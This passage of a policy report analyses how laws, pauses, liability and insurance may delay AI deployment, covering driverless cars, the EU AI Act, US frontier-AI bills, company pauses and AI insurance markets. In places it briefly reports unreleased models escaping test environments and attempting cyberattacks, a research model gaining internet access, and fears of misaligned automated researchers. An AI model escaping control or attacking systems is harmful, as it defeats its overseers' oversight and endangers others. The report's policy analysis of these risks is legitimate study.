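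| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

The law does not explain most of these delays. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let companies run driverless cars without a special state permit. Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open its service to the public in Austin until March 2025, seven and a half years after that law took effect. If permits had been the main obstacle elsewhere, we would expect companies to have launched in Texas first.

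California requires companies to get a series of permits from two agencies, which could have delayed Waymo's full driverless service in San Francisco by at most 17 months. Waymo opened a driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. It didn't begin driverless trips in San Francisco until 17 months later, in March 2022, and then with only its own employees aboard. After another 17 months, in August 2023, the state allowed it to charge the public for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Waymo would have spent some of that second period testing even if it hadn't needed permits.

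Much of the apparent technical delay in deploying driverless cars was the time needed to show that they were safe. Fatal crashes are so rare that test drives provide evidence slowly. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. A careful company would want such evidence even if the law didn't require it, although companies and regulators have accepted records of less serious crashes instead of waiting for it.

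Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A forecast of deployment has to allow for the possibility that one serious accident will end a service that has passed every earlier step.

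By the summer of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in parts of five American metropolitan areas. The law was a bigger obstacle in some of the cities it wanted to enter next. New York City let it start testing in August 2025, but only with a trained specialist behind the wheel. As the cars improve, rules like this one will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

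### The EU AI Act's timetable

Medical devices and cars had safety regulators long before AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in many industries and sets duties according to how risky the use is. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses it counts as high-risk, including marking exams, sorting job applications, assessing who can have a loan and assisting in surgery. Makers of such systems must manage their risks, check the quality of the data and make sure people can oversee them. For most of the listed uses, the maker itself checks that the system meets these requirements, so it does not have to wait for an official to approve the product.

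The duties start at different times.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
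| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, postponed from August 2027 |

The two postponements come from a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, points out that the amendments changed the dates for stand-alone systems without reducing what companies must do about risk, data and human oversight. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Some countries had also not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. Like the makers of drug-eluting stents before 2008, European companies faced a legal requirement but had no agreed way to show that they met it.

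The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from the day of its June vote, presents the changes as help for companies that have to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the EU has only gained time. If she is right, companies will face the same difficulties at the end of 2027, but 16 months may be enough if the main problem was the missing standards.

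Member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The original deadline was less than five weeks away. Companies that had put off preparing lost nothing, and some may wait again in 2027, hoping for another postponement.

The effect on a forecast depends mainly on whether a system arrives before or after these dates. A bank that introduces AI for loan decisions in early 2027 will not yet face the high-risk duties. If AI that can run the whole loan department first exists in 2028, the duties will apply from the start, and the postponement will not have brought its deployment forward.

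### Why some AI products reach Europe late

Companies have released several well-known AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, and have usually blamed its laws.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
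| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition rules for large platforms |

The AI Act cannot have been the direct cause, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America at the same time that month, five days after those duties took effect. These examples of late releases also don't show the average delay, because late releases are more likely to make the news than simultaneous ones.

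Even the laws that companies named may explain only part of the delay. Google offered Bard from the first day in Britain, whose data protection law was nearly the same as the EU's. Bard's EU release was delayed after Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information, so the regulator's questions mattered more than the wording of the law. Apple's EU release came in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, and translation alone might have delayed it until then. Apple was also campaigning against the competition rules it blamed, so it had a reason to exaggerate their effect.

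Small companies may respond to European rules differently from large ones. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries which found that after the EU's data protection law took effect, profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets. Profits fell more at small technology firms, but did not decline significantly at big IT service providers. A large company can withstand a five-month delay in releasing a product in Europe, but a small one may never release it there. Azamatov and colleagues cite surveys in which medical device manufacturers report moving their first approvals and launches away from the EU.

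### When approval speeds adoption

Approval can also shorten the lag, because buyers hesitate over a product that has not been independently checked. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the European and American markets for heart stents. American rules required more testing, which delayed new products and raised their cost, but doctors learned from the tests which stents worked. In their model, the American level of testing struck about the best possible balance between the benefits and the delay, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

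Lighter rules have worked well for other devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied device types for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements. More companies entered these markets, and the quality of new technology improved. Severe adverse events did not increase overall, and they fell where the technology was mature or makers faced more legal liability for harm. The two studies are compatible if testing matters most before anyone knows how well a technology works, and if the threat of lawsuits can later partly replace testing. Medical AI is still at that early stage, so stents are the closer comparison.

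Longer reviews may also find real problems. Mezher (2017), in *Longer Review Times Associated With Fewer Adverse Events for High-Risk Heart Devices*, reports an analysis in which devices that spent longer in review later had fewer reports of harm. The link does not prove that longer reviews make devices safer. But if a rushed product injures patients, hospitals may become wary of similar products for years, which would outweigh the few months saved by a faster review.

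People who work in the field complain about missing rules as well as complicated ones. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, participants from drug and device companies said their employers were used to strict approval and became very cautious without clear rules. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* predicts that healthcare providers will favour suppliers that are ready for the FDA's requirements. It also notes that it is unsettled who is liable when a continually changing algorithm harms a patient, and that FDA approval may not settle this. Utah's agreement at least prevents the company from passing its liability on to patients.

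Many uses of AI require no approval, so approval rules neither help nor delay them. The European Commission says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. A company can use AI to draft job advertisements without meeting any of the duties for high-risk systems, but those duties apply if it uses AI to choose among the applicants.

Most regulated professions include some tasks that need approval before AI can do them and some that don't. Suppose a doctor spends half her week on notes, letters and scheduling, and the other half examining and treating patients. A hospital could give the first half to AI as soon as the AI is good enough, years before it has permission to use AI for the second. Five doctors could then see as many patients as ten do now. Approval rules could therefore prevent AI from completely replacing any doctor but do little to delay its first effects on how many doctors the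 hospital hires.

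## How laws and pauses aimed at the most capable models change the dates

A measure aimed at frontier models, the most capable models in existence, can delay the use of AI in many occupations at once, because the same general model may do the work in all of them. A rule on AI doctors, by contrast, does not change when a bank or an engineering firm can use AI. If a government stops a company from releasing a frontier model, it delays every product that depends on that model. Stopping the company from training the model also moves the capability date later.

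| Form | What the developer must do | Date it can delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audit | Disclose its safety practices and let outsiders check them | None directly |
| Review before release | Let an evaluator test the model before customers get it | Deployment |
| Temporary pause | Stop training or using certain models for a time | Capability and deployment |
| Ban | Never build certain systems | Capability and deployment, possibly for good |

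### Voluntary audits and early access

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met government officials and agreed on these:

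| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these commitments requires a company to hold a model back. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. The accord could still cause a delay if an auditor found a problem and the company chose to stop and fix it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding, which would make it matter more.

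The government also tests some models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a wider voluntary framework for such reviews, but the government has kept the framework's terms confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell how much time the reviews add.

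Even a compulsory review may add little delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan that would require the Center to evaluate models before release but not let it block them. If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The review could therefore delay release only until the deadline, and might not delay it at all if the company was still running its own tests, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4.

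### When the government could block a model

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans and pay for yearly audits. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need assessments from evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department.

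Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft's test for blocking a model, which uses the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The two bills differ in who applies the test and which dangers count.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
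|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Cause | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control |
| Urgency | The risk is "present or impending" | The risk is foreseeable and imminent |
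| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order halting a model before completing a full assessment. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and would lapse after 45 days at most. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to rule on it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding that the danger still existed. The longest halt without a renewal would be 135 days, and stopping a model for a year would take three renewals.

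Unlike a law that controlled only sales, the order could delay SAR, because it could cover development and internal use as well as release.

Anthropic's draft would make a halt much harder to obtain. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and automated AI research, but argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

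Both tests are for emergencies, so they would probably not delay the release of most models. The assessments could take longer, but the Foundation for American Innovation expects developers to avoid evaluators known to be slow. Competition for developers' business could also make evaluators lenient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, fears this would happen under Anthropic's draft because evaluators would not need a licence that the government could revoke.

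The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, while better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. A developer might eventually build a dangerous model below the threshold, and the Secretary would have no power under the bill to stop it.

### The dispute over state laws

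California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier models. California's mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so it has little direct effect on release dates. A state could go further and require its approval before a release. If California did, a developer that did not want to lose customers there might delay the model everywhere.

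The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, including any requirement for approval before release. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's office presents a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. An earlier version of the bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

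Anthropic's draft overrides much the same state laws, and Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Critics object that if Congress removes the states' powers and then passes no stronger law, nobody will be able to tighten the rules as AI improves.

### What the proposed ban would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September. They say it would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. MeriTalk describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency.

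The bill's summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is much broader than the usual one and close to RAND Europe's definition of AGI. If the ban worked, the event whose date most of the forecasts estimate would never legally happen in America. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

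The temporary pause could also easily last two or three years, although the summary gives no length. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it took a year to open. A new AI agency would have to hire staff who understand frontier models, write its rules and probably defend them in court.

Reason reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would target the step that the early forecasts depend on most. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from ordinary programming with AI.

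### How long actual halts have lasted

An American government order has already interrupted access to frontier models once. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before letting foreign nationals use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) called the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations to date.

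OpenAI has paused its own work twice. Axios reported in August that the company was stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause that began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

| Halt | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Customers' access | 19 days |
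| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act order without renewal | Development, release or internal use | Up to 135 days |
| Pause requested in an open letter of 2023 | Training of the most powerful models | At least 6 months, but it never happened |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | Until a regulator has rules in place |

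The actual pauses have been short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, in which time horizons would grow by about 6% if they double every four months. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. If each day of pause delays progress by a day, a five-year international agreement would delay the capability more than 160 times as long as OpenAI's pause.

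A pause in training may delay progress by less time than the pause lasts. Researchers can analyse old experiments and prepare new ones while training is stopped. If companies keep installing chips during a long pause, they can train larger models as soon as it ends and recover some of the lost time. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders proposed in the US Senate in 2026, would instead stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. That would limit how much companies could catch up, but they could continue to train models in existing data centres.

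A pause may delay deployment by less than it delays the capability. Suppose a bank needs three years to reorganise around an AI that can run its loan department, and it could do two of those years' work with existing models. Without a pause, the AI arrives in January 2028, the bank starts then, and it finishes in January 2031. With a two-year pause, the AI arrives in January 2030. If the bank uses those two years to prepare, it still finishes in January 2031. A bank that waits for the AI before starting would finish in January 2033.

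### A pause in one company or country

A pause by one developer can delay the world's capability date only until a competitor catches up. Suppose an American company would build an automated researcher in January 2028 and a Chinese company would follow nine months later. If America alone pauses for three years, the American date becomes January 2031. The Chinese company still builds its system in October 2028, so the world's capability date moves by only nine months. Countries that buy Chinese AI could deploy it more than two years before America, unless American firms buy it too.

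The delay abroad could be longer than the nine-month lead, because developers behind the leader learn from its published methods and train on its models' answers, and they would lose that help if the leader stopped. The gap could also close faster. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

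Restrictions on release can instead delay AI more abroad than at home. The June order did not forbid Americans to use Anthropic's models. They lost access only because the company withdrew the models from everyone. If companies could reliably check their users' nationality, a similar order might delay deployment in Europe but not in America.

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI, but they have announced no limit on training. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement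 after the talks mentioned this. An incident channel could make a later agreement easier to negotiate, but it does not by itself delay the arrival or deployment of transformative AI.

### The argument over pacing

The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause. If companies will not agree to one, it asks them at least to slow development substantially. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make an automated researcher reliably share human goals. If such an AI designed its own successors, people might be unable to correct the result. A pause before SAR would give researchers time to work on this problem while they can still check what the AI does.

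Competition makes such a pause difficult even for leaders who want one. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also stop. In February Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all later called for slower development, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes these calls and proposes "trade throttling" as a way to reach an agreement.

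Each leader's support for a pause depends on trusting the others to keep to it. If six companies each had an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all six would comply would be 26%. A law would help by punishing companies that broke the pause, although Congress cannot fine a laboratory in Beijing. The FRONTIER Act's fine for ignoring an emergency order is up to $10 million a day.

An international pause would also need inspectors who could detect forbidden training. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors who find one still have to determine whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. More efficient training methods would make detection harder, because a developer could use fewer chips. If only law-abiding companies observed the pause, the most reckless developer might end up in the lead.

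Opponents also point to the benefits people would lose. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026). The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected very capable AI to add one percentage point to annual growth in the long run. If it does, delaying it by a year would leave the American economy about 1% smaller in each later year than without the delay, a loss of roughly $300 billion a year at its present size. If the AI would have found new medical treatments, the delay would also mean that some people die who could have been saved.

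Counting only economic output, a one-year pause would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. The AI Futures Project clearly thinks a pause would reduce the risk by more than that. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may agree about the danger but still oppose a pause in 2027, because researchers would spend the extra year studying systems very different from the ones that eventually become dangerous.

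### Whether any of this will become law

No prediction market or expert panel appears to have published a probability that the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft or the proposed ban will become law, or that America and China will agree to a pause. Any such probability in a forecast of AI deployment is therefore the forecaster's own judgement.

The FRONTIER Act is still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Only about 2% of bills in recent Congresses became law. This one has a better chance than most because it has sponsors from both parties and public concern about AI has grown since July. But when its sponsors released an earlier draft in June, the Institute for Law & AI noted that neither seemed to have the backing of their party's leaders. Axios' *What's inside the House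 draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that month that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements. The ban has less visible support, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much it would attract.

A law's requirements could also come too late to change the earliest forecast dates. If the FRONTIER Act took effect on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write the main rules, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish their safety plans. The AI Futures Project forecasts that SAR will probably exist by then. The Secretary could use emergency powers sooner, because they do not depend on those rules.

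The government can also act without a new law, as it did with an order in June. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes that order as an unprecedented use of export controls, and a court might reject a similar one. The FRONTIER Act would restrict this power by making its emergency orders the government's only way to halt a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Because a short halt doesn't require a new law, one in the next year is more likely than Congress passing a bill. A halt lasting several years would probably need both a law and an agreement with China.

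## How insurance and liability limit deployment

A firm that has every permission it needs to use an AI system may still be unable to use it because no insurer will cover the harm it could do. Customers, lenders and hospitals often refuse to deal with anyone uninsured, even where the law doesn't require insurance. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want to sell to large businesses.

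American hospitals generally require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, and some states make it a condition of practising. Law firms in England and Wales need professional indemnity insurance to operate. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show they could pay $5 million in damages. A bank that lends money for an office tower usually requires the owner to insure it, and may treat a lapse in cover as a breach of the loan agreement.

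If an insurer excludes AI designs that no engineer has checked, an engineering firm could either turn down jobs that require cover or pay an engineer to check every drawing. Most firms would presumably pay the engineer, so the exclusion would often limit AI to assisting engineers rather than stop its use.

### What an insurer needs to set a price

An insurer sets its price by estimating the average cost of claims, then adding its expenses and a return for the investors whose money it holds in reserve. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether a risk is insurable. Losses must happen by chance, the insurer must be able to estimate their likelihood and size, and one loss must not make others more likely. The largest possible loss must be limited, the price must suit both insurer and customer, and customers must be unlikely to cause losses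 deliberately or become careless once they are insured.

Insurers have difficulty estimating losses from AI because it changes faster than they can collect claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) notes that this data can take a year or more to influence an insurer's prices. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months, then after a year agents will be handling tasks eight times as long as those that produced the claims.

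The available figures are also hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst incidents also became more serious. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

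A long loss history helps insurers price a risk, but it isn't essential. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were pricing nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, although very few had occurred, partly because their engineers inspected the plants. An insurer could similarly test an AI system before covering it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if others accepted this argument.

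Insurers also need to know who will be liable. If an AI recommends the wrong drug, the patient might sue the hospital, the company that sold the product or the developer of the underlying model. Until courts settle how to divide liability among them, each defendant's insurer has to allow for paying the whole claim. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which makes it more important to settle who is liable.

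A change in the law can also raise the cost of many policies at once. Trout and colleagues write that American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine shifted in ways insurers had not predicted. One appeal court ruling on AI could similarly raise the cost of policies that insurers have already sold.

### When all the claims come at once

Suppose an insurer sells a thousand policies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. The expected total loss is $10 million a year, but the insurer's risk depends on whether the clients' AI systems fail separately or together.

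If failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically differs from its average, is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million. If every client relies on one model that fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is then $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $100 million.

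European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive foreseeable losses in 99.5% of years. The last row of the table assumes that investors supply the part of this money that premiums don't cover, and want a 10% annual return on it. The row excludes the insurer's running costs.

| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
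| Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per policy | About $10,800 | About $100,000 |

The average loss is the same in both columns, but the shared failure makes the policy more than nine times as expensive. Few firms would pay $100,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Selling more policies solves the problem of unpredictable claims only if failures are independent. If they were, selling 10,000 policies would reduce the standard deviation from about 31% of expected claims to 10%. If all the clients still relied on one model, the standard deviation would remain about ten times expected claims, however many policies the insurer sold.

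The real market lies between the two columns. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. If the thousand clients were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would still be about $57 million. Most companies that build products on these models keep a backup from another provider, which helps during an outage but not after thousands of customers have followed bad advice.

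Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only truly new insurability problem among the AI risks they studied. Insurers mostly handle it by excluding failures of the underlying model or capping each policy at tens of millions of dollars. These measures protect insurers but leave customers without cover for the failure they are least able to prevent.

### Exclusions and specialist cover in late 2026

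Most business insurance policies previously did not mention AI, so they could cover losses it caused. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers had not been charging for this risk, and some are now excluding it from coverage.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most American liability insurers use. In July 2025, Verisk published optional AI exclusions for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three exclusions for general liability policies.

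| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system able to "create content or responses", including text, images and code. The words "arising out of" may matter even more than the definition. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), the head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage warns that a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to.

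Trades Coverage found no filings of these exclusions with state regulators in mid-2025. By 31 July 2026 it counted 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. These records don't show how many policies contain the exclusions, because an insurer that files in many states creates many records, and a filing allows it to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may hold back because they could lose customers to competitors.

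An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley could be more important for professional work. It applies to policies for directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, and excludes claims over almost any use or development of AI. An accountant whose AI miscalculates a client's tax would usually look to a professional policy, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and offences such as libel.

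A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London market in April 2025. Trout and colleagues put the highest coverage limits at $50 million, which they say is 1% to 10% of what the largest users will need. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers were specialising, for instance in deepfakes or in false statements by chatbots. Their comparison relied mainly on public descriptions, which may overstate what the contracts cover.

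Rosanes reports that small contractors cannot yet buy replacement cover from an "admitted" insurer, one whose products state regulators have approved. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when insurers excluded cyberattacks from general policies. Another Rosanes article, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), describes a market that is split on AI cover and has no clear standard.

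Audit standards could make more cover available. Under some standards, specialists try every quarter to make a company's AI agents fail, which gives insurers more recent evidence than an annual questionnaire. Insurers supported similar testing in 1894, when they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Its mark became a common condition of insurance and later entered building codes. The outside audits promised under the White House accord might eventually give insurers similar evidence about the models themselves.

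### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In August 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. Insurers had no record of accidents, and one accident could produce thousands of claims. They formed pools that together offered $60 million of liability cover per plant, a very large sum at the time. But a government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor suppliers told Congress they would not continue without more protection.

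The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. It required operators to buy the private cover, committed the government to another $500 million, and capped total liability at $560 million. The insurance gap had lasted three years, but it probably delayed the first plants by less, because several companies had received construction permits in 1956 and reactors took years to design and build anyway.

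Congress intended the arrangement to last ten years, but has kept renewing it. Private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. The government backs the industry for larger accidents. Trout and colleagues report that the government has made a modest profit from the scheme. But it was carrying the risk of a disaster that did not happen, so the profit does not show that the protection was free. Opponents objected that the cap could leave victims without full compensation, but the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

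### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American against a new strain of swine flu, and Congress provided $135 million. In June insurers told the vaccine's manufacturers that they would not cover claims for injuries. Some 200 million people were to be vaccinated, so many would fall ill by coincidence soon afterwards, and even unsuccessful lawsuits would be expensive to defend.

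In 1976, manufacturers would not release the swine flu vaccine unless the government took on the liability. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* reports that the Centers for Disease Control had proposed a compensation law in January, before the outbreak, but an official in the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem."

After a dispute of about two months, Congress passed a law that made the government the defendant for injury claims. Ford signed it on 12 August, and vaccinations began on 1 October. Insurance caused only part of the wait, because children had responded poorly to a single dose and researchers needed a second trial.

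The insurers' caution proved justified. The government stopped the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid more than $70 million. The expected pandemic never came. *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability* describes the permanent system that America later created for many vaccines, which uses a tax on sales to pay for injuries and protects manufacturers from most lawsuits.

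Insurers can also withdraw cover from activities that are already widespread. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped insuring against terrorism. Property owners could no longer meet the insurance terms in their loans, which delayed large construction projects.

| Case | Length of the gap | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1954–57 | Three years | Congress added public money and capped liability |
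| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Two months | Congress took on the liability |
| Terrorism cover, 2001–02 | Fourteen months | Congress agreed to share very large losses |

Congress acted fastest when it feared an epidemic within months. If it considered AI deployment as urgent, a lack of insurance might cause only a short delay. But these cases are well known because the government intervened. Histories of insurance are less likely to include technologies that companies quietly abandoned because they couldn't get cover, so the delay could be longer than three years.

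### Compulsory insurance and state backstops

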